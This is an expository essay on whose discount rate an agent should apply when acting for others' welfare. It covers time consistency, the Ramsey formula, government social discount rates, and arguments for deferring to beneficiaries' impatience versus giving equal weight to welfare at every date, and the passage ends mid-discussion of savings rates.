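# Which discount rate an agent should use when acting for the welfare of others

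## What discounting is, and whose rate is in question

Discounting is the practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Economists, governments and moral philosophers use it to compare effects that occur at different times. Most of the theory concerns a person planning for their own future, or a state planning for its citizens. A narrower question is whose discount rate to use when one party acts for the good of another. The agent is the party who decides, such as a parent, trustee, donor, government or machine, and the beneficiary is the person whose welfare the agent means to serve. The two may disagree about how much less a later benefit should count.

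Suppose an agent can give a beneficiary either 100 units of welfare now or 150 units in ten years. The units measure how well the person's life goes, not money. The beneficiary discounts future welfare at 8% a year and the agent at 1%. At the beneficiary's rate, the later benefit is worth about 69 units today (150 divided by 1.08 ten times), so the agent should give now. At the agent's rate, it is worth about 136, so the agent should wait. The break-even rate, at which 100 grows to 150 in ten years, is about 4.1%. The agent and the beneficiary don't disagree about any facts, but the right choice still depends on whose rate the agent uses.

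The discount rate determines how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. The discount factor is the weight of a benefit one year away relative to the same benefit now. It is usually calculated as 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate, which gives 0.926 for 8% and 0.990 for 1%. An 8% rate therefore reduces the weight by about 7.4% a year. The weights at these two rates move further apart as the delay grows from ten years, when they are 46% and 91%, to fifty years, when they are 2% and 61%.

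It also matters what the weights apply to. Momentary welfare is how well a person's life goes in one period; economists call it felicity or instantaneous utility. Forward-looking wellbeing is a person's own valuation, at one date, of present and future momentary welfare, discounted at that person's rate. If u is momentary welfare and d is the person's discount factor, forward-looking wellbeing at date t is

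W(t) = u(t) + d·u(t+1) + d²·u(t+2) + …

*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) uses the example of someone who has just won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. If the trip is worth 100 units, every other week is worth zero, and the winner discounts by a factor of 0.9 per week, then momentary welfare is 0 this week, 0 next week and 100 in the week of the trip, while forward-looking wellbeing is 81, then 90, then 100. A friend who wants next week to go well for the winner could be concerned with momentary welfare, which is 0 that week, or with forward-looking wellbeing, which is 90. On Galperti and Strulovici's reading, standard theory tends to overlook this distinction, since it accounts for people looking ahead today but not for their still looking ahead next week. The 100 and the 150 in the opening example are amounts of momentary welfare.

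### Constant rates and plans that hold

The calculations so far used exponential discounting, which applies the same factor d to every year of delay, so a benefit t years away has weight d^t. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) found that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not keep to the plan that looked best at the start, even if nothing unexpected happens. The person will keep to it only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate, as exponential discounting does. Economists call discounting time-consistent if a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps fall due.

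In Strotz's example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. Under a constant discount rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person will choose the same division a year later. Under any other pattern of discounting, this relative importance changes as the dates approach, and the original plan no longer looks best.

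The result assumes that weight depends on distance from the present. A person may highly value champagne next 26 September because the day is close or because it is a birthday, and only the closeness changes as time passes. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the schedule of weights vary with the decision-maker's age. They proved that plans stay consistent over time if and only if each later schedule is a rescaled copy of the first over the remaining dates. Someone who cares equally about everything up to a fixed date, and about nothing after it, meets this condition without having a constant discount rate. Someone who always looks two steps ahead does not meet it, and sometimes does badly as a result. In one of their examples, the reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the decision-maker waits. The two-step planner always intends to stop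 at the next step, so they never stop and never collect a reward.

None of this helps us choose between 8% and 1%, because both are constant rates, and a person who keeps to either will carry out their plans.

People often depart from a constant discount rate by giving extra weight to the immediate present. This present bias makes them reverse their plans when the moment comes. Lattimore and Hutter give the standard example: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A common model multiplies everything after the present by an additional factor, β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. Suppose β = 0.9, and ignore the ordinary discount, which is tiny over a single day. A month ahead, the two sums are worth 90 and 99, so the person plans to wait. On the day, they are worth 100 and 99, so the person takes the $100.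 A present-biased beneficiary therefore has no single rate that an agent could look up and apply, because the rate is high over the first day and low after that.

### Reasons to favour the sooner benefit

A person may prefer 100 now to 150 later for several reasons. Only one of them is pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a research review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), stresses the importance of separating time preference from other reasons people favour the present. Strotz cites the nineteenth-century economist Jevons, who had already drawn this distinction. Jevons thought that sensible people would discount only for uncertainty, but observed that people in fact discount for remoteness itself.

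Uncertainty about the benefit is the simplest of the other reasons. An agent who thinks a promise of 150 units in ten years has a 60% chance of being kept should treat it as 90 units before applying any discount.

Death works in the same way, but discounting for it is easy to mistake for impatience because, as Lattimore and Hutter note, a constant chance of dying in each period produces exponential discounting by itself. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference and puts the beneficiary's risk of death at 1% a year. The beneficiary then has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years, so the later benefit of 150 units is worth about 136. The agent in the opening example reached the same figure through a pure time preference of 1%, but the two agree only because both rates happen to be 1%. If the beneficiary's health improves, only the agent who discounts for death has a reason to revise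 the figure. If the 150 is already an average that allows for early death, that agent should take nothing off, because doing so would count the risk twice.

For humanity as a whole, the risk that corresponds to an individual's death is extinction. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, included 0.1% a year in its discount rate for the chance that later generations will not exist. That implies about a 90% chance that people will still exist in a century. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) call both the 0.1% figure and the assumption that it stays constant over time somewhat arbitrary, which seems fair.

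Later recipients may also be richer. An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if incomes rise, a pound delivered later buys less welfare. Economists combine this consideration with pure time preference in a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (goods and services measured in money), δ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly percentage growth of consumption per person. The value of an extra pound falls by η per cent when consumption rises by 1 per cent. An extra pound therefore loses about η times g per cent of its value each year because its recipients are better off, and a further δ per cent because of the delay itself.

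Millner and Heal illustrate η by imagining a pound moved from one person to another who has half as much, with part of the pound lost on the way. At η = 1 the transfer is worth making if no more than half is lost, and at η = 2 if no more than three quarters is lost.

Government practice supplies a worked case. A social discount rate is the rate a public body uses to compare costs and benefits at different dates, and the British one appeared in February 2026 in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). The Treasury put pure time preference at 0.5%, added 1% for catastrophic risk, and took η as 1 and growth as 2%:

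r = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

At that rate, £150 in ten years is worth about £106 today, slightly more than £100 now. The same guidance set a rate of 1.5% for effects on health and length of life. This rate left out the growth term because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as the person living it gets richer. The government could therefore consistently use two rates at once, one for things that money buys and one for something closer to welfare itself.

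Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the Treasury, has since changed the inputs. It lowered growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% because the chance of economic disasters makes saving more valuable. This gives 1.875%. After comparing that result with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries, the review settled on 2%, plus 1% for the risk of a typical project. The government then cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom also objected to the old allowance for catastrophe, which had combined extinction, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified proportions.

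Different ethical assumptions can produce a total such as 3.5%. Millner and Heal compare the older British values with those of the economist Christian Gollier, who sets δ at zero and η at 2. With growth of 2%, Gollier's values give 4%, before a small deduction for uncertainty about growth. The two recommendations are nearly the same, but only the British one rests partly on impatience. Even some people who accept the formula's logic criticize it. Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that the passage of time is a poor proxy for growth over climate horizons.

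Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, thinks that much of the quarrel between philosophers and economists comes from missing this distinction. Economists usually discount commodities, but philosophers take them to be discounting people's wellbeing, and one can consistently discount commodities without discounting wellbeing. For instance, the return on invested money is a reason to value a pound now above a pound later, but it doesn't settle how much future welfare matters. In the choice between 100 and 150, the units are already welfare. An agent who applied 3.5% to them would be adjusting twice for the beneficiary getting richer, because the 150 already takes that into account.

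### Who is served, and what the agent's own rate means

Broome pictures the results of a policy as a grid, with people along one side, dates along the other and an amount of wellbeing at each point. Choosing between 100 now and 150 later means choosing between two points on the grid, and it matters a great deal whether both points are in the same person's life.

In the opening example, the same individual gives up the early benefit and receives the later one, and that individual has a discount rate for this trade. Deference is the policy of weighing a beneficiary's present and future as the beneficiary does. If we set aside present bias, an agent following it has a definite rate to use here.

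The instruction becomes less clear with several living people. If the agent can give 100 to Ana now or 150 to Ben in ten years, neither Ana's 8% nor Ben's rate can guide the choice, because each describes trades within one person's life. Broome makes a parallel point about market prices, which show how each person values one good against another but not whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Even if Ana and Ben would each receive a share at both dates, their rates may differ, and the agent would then need a way to combine them.

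People not yet born have no discount rate for an agent to consult. Someone born in 2100 may one day have a preference between welfare in 2110 and in 2120, but will never have had to trade their own welfare in 2026 against welfare in 2100. Interest rates are not a substitute because, as Millner and Heal point out, they reflect the preferences of people now alive, while those with most at stake in effects a century away are absent from the market. How plausible the β model is also depends on whose welfare is being discounted. Economists first used it for generations, assuming that people care markedly less about later generations than about their own. Galperti and Strulovici find this natural enough when the later parties are "unborn strangers", but much harder to justify when they are the same person a little older.

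The phrase "the agent's own rate" has two meanings as well. It can mean the agent's impatience, as shown in how the agent borrows, saves and puts off visits to the dentist, or it can mean the agent's considered moral judgement about how much other people's later welfare should count. The same person can have both, and they can differ. A trustee who spends each month's salary by the twentieth may still judge, on reflection, that a ward's welfare at sixty matters as much as at thirty.

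A well-known dispute over climate policy arose partly from this ambiguity. According to an economics textbook, CORE Econ's *Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet*, Nicholas Stern discounted at 1.4%: 1.3% because later generations will probably be richer, and 0.1% for the risk of extinction. William Nordhaus also used 1.3% for growth but added 3% for impatience, which he estimated from market interest rates, for a total of 4.3%. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth $24.90 today at Stern's rate and $1.48 at Nordhaus's. Critics of Nordhaus replied that people's impatience about their own consumption is a psychological fact, and no reason to discount the needs of others.

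The Treasury's guidance of February 2026 used both meanings. It defined δ as society's impatience, but for projects lasting more than fifty years it also required a second calculation without δ. It cited the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is ethically indefensible when there are large, irreversible transfers from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and publish the undiscounted effects for each year, so that officials can discuss fairness separately.

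The agent with 100 or 150 units to give would have to defend the 1% differently under each meaning. If the 1% is only temperament, using it makes the beneficiary's life depend on who happened to get the job, and an agent with an impatience of 12% would hand over 100 units at once to someone who would rather wait for 150. If it is a moral judgement, the agent can give reasons for it, and the beneficiary can object that the agent is being paternalistic. Millner and Heal take that objection seriously when it is made against governments, but add that anyone who weighs one person's wellbeing against another's has to make ethical judgements anyway. Ramsey's remark, which Broome quotes, that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" applies to the moral judgement, not to the trustee's own spending habits.

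## The case for using the time preferences of the people served

The beneficiary who discounts at 8% would take 100 units now over 150 in ten years. If an agent makes them wait, they can object that it is their life and that they have already weighed the two dates. An agent who follows deference accepts this objection and gives the 100 now. Economists and philosophers have defended this policy by appeal to consumer choice, democracy, what is good for a person and what it means to care about someone. Some of these defences apply much more widely than others.

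### Consumer sovereignty

Economists usually let people's own preferences, as revealed by their choices, settle what counts as a benefit to them, a principle called consumer sovereignty. If a household buys beer rather than books, an economist valuing a policy counts the beer at what the household would pay for it, without asking whether the books would have done more good. In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz extended the principle to impatience. They found it hard to see why anyone who accepts revealed preference for current goods should disregard it "in the realm of time". Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, quote the remark as typical of economists, though they reject the view themselves.

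This argument depends only on consistency, not on whether impatience is wise. A critic who lets people buy beer but overrules their preference for sooner over later has to explain what is wrong with impatience that isn't also wrong with a taste for beer.

According to Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the economist Arthur Pigou held in 1920 that market prices match people's real needs closely enough for governments to rely on them, with "one very important exception". This was time preference, which he put down to defective reasoning. Older writers had agreed. David Hume wrote that no quality in human nature causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than preferring what is present to what is remote. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought legislators should know that people discount the future, because a distant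 punishment deters less. But he also blamed low saving on irrational time preference, and wanted governments to teach people out of it. John Stuart Mill accepted that people are generally the best judges of their own interests, but listed time preference as one of two main exceptions, along with children.

In the 1930s and 1940s, most economists stopped trying to measure how well off people were and asked instead how far people got what they wanted. After that, Pigou's exception looked arbitrary. Otto Eckstein argued in 1957 that using the public's own discount rate was a direct application of consumer sovereignty. In 1963, Stephen Marglin called Pigou's scepticism "authoritarian".

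Whether Pigou or Marglin was right depends partly on the kind of impatience. Someone who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100 on the day has overturned their own plan without learning anything new, so an agent who holds them to the plan can claim their authority. A steady 8% discount rate involves no such reversal. An agent could call it a mistake only by using a standard of the person's good that doesn't come from their own preferences, and consumer sovereignty rules out such standards. Robinson suggests a middle position, that a government can follow the preferences people would hold after reflection and debate, because people often know their opinions are fallible and look for chances to improve them. An agent who did this might use a rate well below 8%, though not necessarily zero.

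Robinson takes a harder objection from an early paper by Broome. Liberals value people making their own choices, but it does not follow that those choices are good for the people who make them, or that someone choosing on their behalf should make the same choices. Broome argued that if the government is going to choose in any case, it should choose what is in people's best interests.

An agent who can give the beneficiary a sum of money to spend or save needs no discount rate, and respect for liberty is a strong reason to hand the money over. But the argument from liberty does not apply when the agent cannot pass the choice on, as when deciding when to build a flood wall. Using the beneficiaries' time preferences then requires another premise, that people judge well what will be good for them ten or thirty years from now. Robinson doubts this premise because people have little practice at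 decisions about events decades away and may regret the ones they make.

The agent's own actions can also change the preferences of the people served. The philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that today's environmental decisions will help determine what later people are like and what they want. Parents influence their children's preferences even more. A seven-year-old's impatience is a poor guide to how much to save for the child's education, and by the time the child is twenty, the parents will have helped form the patience or impatience they would be deferring to.

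### The argument from democracy

Marglin's word "authoritarian" has a political meaning as well as an economic one. According to the political argument, a democratic government acts for the people who elect it, so if most voters care less about the further future, the government should too, and it imposes its own values if it refuses. This differs from consumer sovereignty because people may want different things as voters than their purchases suggest. Eckstein and Marglin thought that people apply a lower discount rate to public projects than to private purchases, and recommended a mixture of market and political evidence. Other economists, such as Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey, proposed to estimate the rate from market behaviour alone. A government that defers to its citizens could therefore arrive at different rates depending on whether it follows their preferences as voters or as consumers.

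In the best-known reply, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit separates two questions. The first is whether a community is morally justified in caring less about the remote effects of its policies. The second is whether its government should overrule its members if most of them think so. A commitment to democracy bears only on the second. If a majority votes to wage an aggressive war and cares nothing about the foreigners it will kill, the vote does not make its indifference right, and few democrats think it does. Likewise, voters who discount the future may be wrong to do so, however many of them there are. John Rawls, whom Robinson quotes, said that a person can oppose a democratic decision about saving, even to the point of civil disobedience, without ceasing to be a democrat.

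Parfit's distinction is sound, and it refutes anyone who treats majority support for discounting as proof that discounting is right. But Parfit sets aside the question of whether to overrule the majority, which is the pressing one for an official. A finance minister who agrees with Parfit that discounting is wrong still has to decide whether to impose that view on an electorate that rejects it. The minister can consistently think the voters are mistaken and still do what they want, as ministers do on many other subjects.

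How much authority the voters have depends on whom their choice harms. Suppose they choose lower taxes now and a smaller state pension in thirty years. Most of the people who will live on the smaller pension are among those who chose it, so the minister has a good reason to go along. Now suppose they choose a cheap way to store radioactive waste that will leak in three centuries. Nobody harmed by the leak will have had a vote. That decision resembles Parfit's war, in which the victims are also outside the electorate. Rawls made a similar point about saving, arguing that the public's decision is more open to question because the later generations it injures are absent. Pigou thought the state was a trustee for the unborn as well as for its present citizens. If that is right, an official who follows only the living has put the preferences of some beneficiaries ahead of the interests of the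 rest.

The democratic argument also doesn't apply to agents who aren't elected, such as parents, trustees and charitable donors. Someone who declines to give a niece her inheritance at eighteen isn't being undemocratic. For these agents, the case for deferring to the beneficiary's time preferences has to rest on the beneficiary's welfare or on the relationship between agent and beneficiary.

### Impatience as part of a person's good

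The economist Tyler Cowen offered a case of the first kind in 2019, in Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations*. Utilitarians can measure how well someone's life goes by pleasure and pain, as Bentham did, or by how far the person's preferences are satisfied. These measures sometimes conflict. A pill that made you enjoy the sight of suffering would add to your pleasure, but you might well refuse it. Cowen thinks a plausible theory gives some weight to both measures.

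The case for impatience is weak on Bentham's measure but stronger on the preference measure. A tooth drilled next month will hurt as much as one drilled today, so putting off the appointment gains nothing. But Cowen imagines a basketball fan who badly wants the New York Knicks to win the championship in 2022, and for whom a title in 2030 would not be nearly as good. The fan may have no reason to care about the date, but has no deeper reason to care about the Knicks either, and a utilitarian who counts preferences still counts the preference for the Knicks. If preferences in general count without a reason behind them, then impatience counts too.

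This gives impatience some weight without making it decisive, so someone can accept everything Cowen says and still reject deference. Suppose an agent averages the two measures when choosing between 100 units now and 150 in ten years. The later benefit is worth about 69 at the beneficiary's 8% discount rate and 150 undiscounted. With equal weights the average is about 110, so the agent should wait, against the beneficiary's wishes. The agent should give the 100 now only if the preference measure gets more than about 62% of the weight.

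The fan in the Knicks example wants a title in a particular year, much as Strotz's champagne drinker may want champagne on a birthday because it is a birthday, so the example is also not quite a case of impatience. An impatient person wants things soon, whatever the date, and by 2029 may look forward to 2030 as eagerly as they once looked forward to 2022. An agent who counts preferences then has to decide whether the earlier preference still counts, which raises the problem of people who disagree with their later selves.

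Cowen holds that this support for impatience disappears between generations, because different people are involved and no one person's preferences cover the trade. The conclusion seems right, but the reason needs correcting. A championship is not an event in the fan's own life in the way that a toothache is. If the fan's wish about the Knicks counts, it seems a living person's wish that prosperity come in 2050 rather than 2100 should count too. But people alive in 2100 will have preferences about their own lives, and a utilitarian who counts preferences has to include those. One person's mild preference about the timing of strangers' lives should carry little weight against what the strangers want for themselves.

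It is also doubtful whether the wish about 2050 has much to do with people's impatience about their own pleasures. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that people who care less about later generations do so because those generations are socially remote, and that distance in time matters only because it is associated with social distance. If so, an economist who measures how fast shoppers discount their own consumption has not measured their attitude to the unborn.

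### Sharing the preferences of someone you care about

The remaining argument starts from a thought experiment in Parfit (1984), who distinguished two attitudes to time. People with a bias towards the near care more about what will happen soon than about what will happen later, and people with a bias towards the future care more about what is still to come than about what is over. To illustrate the second, Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether a painful but safe operation has taken place. The nurse says that either you have already had ten hours of surgery without anaesthetic, or you are about to have one hour of it. In either case, a drug removes the memory afterwards. Parfit expected most people to hope they have had the ten hours, although this would mean nine more hours of pain over their whole life. *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee, 2020)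 notes that philosophers have taken it as self-evident that people have this preference.

A parent can hope that a daughter's life contains less pain overall, or that her pain is already over. The philosopher Caspar Hare found that which one people hope for depends on where the daughter is. Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) reprints a version of his example, in which she is spending the summer at a Japanese monastery and needs her wisdom teeth out. Depending on which drugs are available, she will have a painful extraction on 27 July or an unpleasant but painless one on 29 July. A parent who learns this by letter on the 28th, from far away, usually hopes for the painless extraction on the 29th. A parent who has flown out and is sitting beside her on the 28th, while she sleeps restlessly, usually hopes that the painful one is already over. Most of the people Hare asked thought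 that a parent who felt otherwise in either case was making some kind of mistake.

Hare argues that nobody can rationally keep both attitudes. In Hare (2013), in *Time*, the parents do not know which of two monasteries their daughter is in, so one flies north and the other south. The parent in the north is better at calming her before an operation, and the other parent is better at comforting her afterwards. The northern parent, looking at a sleeping figure in the dark, ranks the possibilities in pairs:

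- If she has had the painful operation, it is better that she is in the south, with the parent who comforts well.
- If she is in the north, close by, it is better that she has had the painful operation than that she still has the milder one to come.
- If she still has the milder operation to come, it is better that she is in the north, with the parent who calms her.
- If she is in the south, far away, it is better that she still has the milder operation to come than that she has had the painful one.

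Together these preferences are circular. The parent ranks "south, operation over" above "north, operation over", which ranks above "north, operation to come", which ranks above "south, operation to come", which ranks above "south, operation over". The parent has to give up at least one of these preferences, and can do so by favouring the daughter's future wherever she is, or by caring about her whole life wherever she is.

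Either choice would make the parent consistent, so Hare relies on the daughter's own attitude to decide between them, as *Time Bias and Altruism* (Sung, 2023) explains. The daughter is almost certainly biased towards the future, so she would rather the operation were behind her. It would be strange if proper concern for her required a parent to want the opposite. The parent should therefore favour her future in both cases, and a parent who is impartial when she is far away is failing to imagine her present condition.

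This is the most attractive of the arguments for deference because it rests on the thought that someone who loves you is on your side, rather than on rights or a theory of welfare. But what the daughter wants changes over time. In his later paper, Hare notes that if the parent will not speak to her for two months, both will wish by the time they talk that she had had the less painful operation. The distant parent's preference contradicts the daughter's preference on the day but agrees with the one she will hold in September.

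Sharing the daughter's bias may also harm her. Hare describes a case adapted from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, which can be changed so that a parent makes the decisions. The daughter is on one of two courses of treatment, but nobody will tell the parent which. Course A involves ten minutes of pain on Tuesday and five on Thursday, while course B involves ten on Thursday alone. On Monday the hospital offers to take a minute off Thursday's pain if she is on A, but add two if she is on B. On Wednesday it offers to take a minute off Thursday's pain if she is on B, but add two if she is on A. Suppose the parent adopts both her bias towards the future and her dislike of risk. On Monday course A looks worse, so the parent accepts the deal as insurance. By Wednesday the Tuesday pain no longer counts, so course B looks worse and the parent accepts again. Together the two deals add a minute of pain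 whichever course she is on. A parent who gave the whole week equal weight would still see A as worse on Wednesday and would refuse the second deal.

Hare does not think this proves that a bias towards the future is irrational, because on Monday the chooser had no control over Wednesday, so no single decision could have produced the better result. Even if that clears the parent of irrationality, the daughter is still a minute worse off, and her welfare was the reason for adopting her preferences.

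### Helping now or saving for old age

Outside odd cases like Dougherty's, a bias towards the future seldom affects what anyone does, because nobody can change the past. The choice between 100 units now and 150 later depends on the bias towards the near, which Hare set aside as "a different thing". Many people, for example, would take a two-day skiing holiday this year over a three-day one in five years. The philosopher Leora Urim Sung argues that if concern for others means adopting their preferences, we should care more about their present suffering than about their suffering in the distant future, because they do.

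The step from one bias to the other can be disputed. Philosophers commonly hold that a bias towards the future is permissible but a bias towards the near is irrational. On that view, a parent might sensibly adopt a daughter's bias towards the future, as a harmless attitude, but not her bias towards the near, as a mistake. Latham, Miller and Norton challenge this contrast in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias* by questioning whether the two biases have separate explanations. The assumption that they do helps make it plausible to judge them differently. Their challenge supports Sung's analogy, but it does not show that either bias deserves respect.

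Sung's main conclusion, which is about money, is that there may be a future date beyond which people should put a stranger's present interests ahead of their own. People are allowed to give their own interests more weight than a stranger's, but they care less about their own future the further away it is. Their concern for it may eventually fall to the level of the concern they ought to have for a stranger today. Suppose you are allowed to count your own present welfare ten times as heavily as a stranger's. If you discount your own future at 8% a year, the two weights become equal after about 30 years. At 1% they become equal after about 231 years, long after your death. Sung grants that there may be no such date within a person's life, and draws a weaker conclusion for that case, which is that discounting still narrows the gap. At 8%, your welfare in twenty years counts only about twice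 as much as the stranger's does now, so you should be willing to give up a little of it to help the stranger a great deal.

That exchange is often available. Sung observes that well-off donors rarely skip the cinema to give to charity, and instead put less into savings. They lose some comfort in retirement, whereas $100 pays for six to eight weeks of therapeutic food for a severely malnourished child. Sung concludes that we should not save for a "cushy retirement" while strangers go hungry.

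Oddly, the conclusion depends on how impatient the donor is. If two people have the same income, the one who discounts at 8% must give away part of a pension that the one who discounts at 1% may keep. Sung accepts something close to this, arguing that people should either give up their bias towards the near or sometimes sacrifice their distant future for others. Sung expects most to find the sacrifice easier. The argument is therefore mainly a charge of inconsistency against people who neglect their own old age in every decision except whether to give to charity.

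Another difficulty, which Tarsney raised with Sung, comes from the way people save. Someone who has saved exactly as much as their impatience warrants values the last $100 in savings as highly as the last $100 of spending, because growth makes up for the discount. At a 5% return, $100 becomes about $432 in thirty years, and the saver has already judged that what this will buy is worth $100 of spending now. Donating from savings is therefore no smaller a sacrifice, by the saver's own judgment, than skipping the cinema. Sung replies that real people do not save so exactly, and that social pressure leads many to save more than their impatience warrants. Bentham and Pigou complained that people save too little. They and Sung could both be right, since they were measuring against what a patient person would save and Sung against what an impatient one would. But Sung's reply needs evidence about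 how savers behave, and the point about social pressure does not provide enough.

The general objection to adopting other people's impatience is that it may be irrational. Parents, for example, do not adopt every foolish preference their children have. Sung answers that parents are a special case, and that a doctor will follow a patient's irrational decision out of respect for the patient's authority over their own body. The doctor example only partly supports Sung's answer. A doctor who accepts a refusal of treatment lets the patient decide, but may still wish the patient had decided otherwise. If the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, the doctor has no decision to respect. Most donors are in the same position, because the strangers they help have not told them anything about timing.

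Sung also defends the bias itself, arguing that it makes sense to prefer the nearer good because the future is uncertain and a person may die tomorrow. But this argument only supports discounting for risk. It doesn't justify following a beneficiary's impatience beyond what their chance of dying warrants.

Much of the conclusion about charity holds even if the argument from deference fails. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, the later version of the paper, Sung (2025) argues for a similar conclusion even if people are biased towards the near future only on their own behalf, and whether or not that bias is rational. This argument relies on the donor's neglect of their own old age and the limits on favouring oneself, rather than on what the recipients prefer.

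Recipients' time preferences matter only for choices within each recipient's own life. Sung suggests in a note that donors should favour charities that relieve present suffering over those whose benefits come much later, such as education, unless the later benefits are large enough. If a single child could have either a meal today or a better wage at thirty, that child's own discount rate is at least relevant. It doesn't help a donor choose between a child who is hungry now and another who will be hungry in 2056, for the same reason that Ana's rate could not settle the choice between Ana and Ben.

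## The case for giving equal welfare equal weight at every date

Suppose an agent can give either 100 units of welfare to Ana now or 150 to Ben in ten years. The agent can't settle this choice by using Ana's discount rate or Ben's. Temporal neutrality means giving equal weight to equal welfare whenever it occurs, so the rate of pure time preference is zero. On this view, if Ana and Ben are otherwise alike, the agent should help Ben, because 150 is more than 100. Temporal neutrality is the agent's own moral judgement, and the agent has to defend it with reasons.

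A neutral agent can still favour the sooner benefit, for instance because Ben's later benefit might never arrive. Neutrality only rules out discounting it further for the ten-year delay itself.

### Why a date should not matter

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it clear that the time at which a person lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness" from a universal point of view. He allowed one exception, because effects on later people are less certain. Pigou blamed discounting on a defective "telescopic faculty", and Ramsey on "weakness of the imagination". Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, illustrates the intuition with a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are the same whenever the headache occurs, it is hard to see how the value of curing it could depend on the year.

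Broome (1992) points out in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* that these are assertions more than arguments. Ramsey may not even have believed his own assertion. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he was repeating Pigou's view to give his model a moral framework. Elsewhere Ramsey wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of almost nothing.

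The case for neutrality therefore rests largely on the consequences of rejecting it. If the weight of a death falls by 5% a year, one death today outweighs 168 deaths a century from now. A lower rate only postpones such results. *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?* (Cowen 2001) repeats an example from Cowen's earlier work with Parfit, in which you learn on your twenty-first birthday that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Even at 1% a year, a unit of welfare in the year Cleopatra died outweighs more than 700 million units today.

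Anyone who discounts future welfare also has to decide whether to apply the same rate to the past. If they do, earlier people count for more than we do. Broome tests this with Shakespeare, who seems to have thought literary fame a great good for an author. If he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his fame. An agent who discounted by date of birth at 1% a year would count a benefit to Shakespeare nearly 100 times as heavily as the same benefit to a baby born in 2026, which few people could believe is right.

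The alternative is to discount only forwards from the present and count everything up to now at full weight. Greaves gives the example of someone whose concern for the future falls by 60% a day, choosing between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. On Monday the two Wednesday doughnuts are worth only 0.8 of the Tuesday one, so the person picks Tuesday. By Wednesday both days count fully, and the person regrets the choice, despite having learned nothing new and having been able to foresee the regret. The beneficiary who discounts at 8% and takes 100 units over 150 may be in the same position ten years later. Greaves adds that this problem is milder than the present-biased person's, because nobody tries to undo a plan halfway through. Although I would therefore not call it proof of irrationality, it leaves the agent without a stable verdict on which choice was better.

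John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, gave a different argument for neutrality. He asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thought they would have no reason to prefer today's discounting of the future to the future's discounting of today, so they would reject both. Broome replies that Rawls confuses treating all dates alike with giving all generations the same principle. At a constant rate, every generation counts its successors a little less than itself and its predecessors a little more. Each could accept that rule, which would require less self-control than neutrality. Broome's reply seems right. Rawls's argument rules out each generation favouring itself but not constant discounting, so the case against constant discounting has to rest on the Shakespeare example instead.

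Cowen and Greaves use cases like the following to argue that pure time preference conflicts with the Pareto principle, the principle that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one. Suppose a clinic could implant a frozen embryo now or in fifty years, and the timing makes no difference to anyone else. If the child's life would contain 70 units of welfare with the earlier birth and 100 with the later one, the later birth is better for the child and worse for nobody. But an agent who discounts welfare at 1% a year counts the later life as 61 units and chooses the earlier birth.

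Broome could not decide how much this argument proves. A person who thinks that later welfare matters less can deny that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are. He compares this view to discounting for distance, which implies that the world gets worse whenever a neighbour moves to India, even if her life there is just as good. But the argument has more force than Broome allows when it is applied to an agent whose whole task is to serve others. The agent in the clinic, for example, claims to be acting for the child but has chosen the worse life for the child.

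### How much people alive now would have to save

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that neutrality would require too much sacrifice from the present generation, because money invested now can buy more later and a great many future people could benefit from it. According to Greaves, Arrow calculated that under plausible assumptions a zero rate would require us to save more than two thirds of our income.

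A simplified model shows where such figures come from. Suppose all income comes from invested wealth, which earns a fixed return r. In the best plan, this return equals the discount rate in Ramsey's formula, r = δ + ηg, so consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η a year. Wealth has to grow at the same speed, which means reinvesting this share of income:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

When δ is zero, the return cancels out and the share of income people should save is 1/η. That is two thirds if η is 1.5, 80% at Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25, and half at Gollier's value of 2. With a 5% return and η at 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1% lowers the share only from 67% to 53%.

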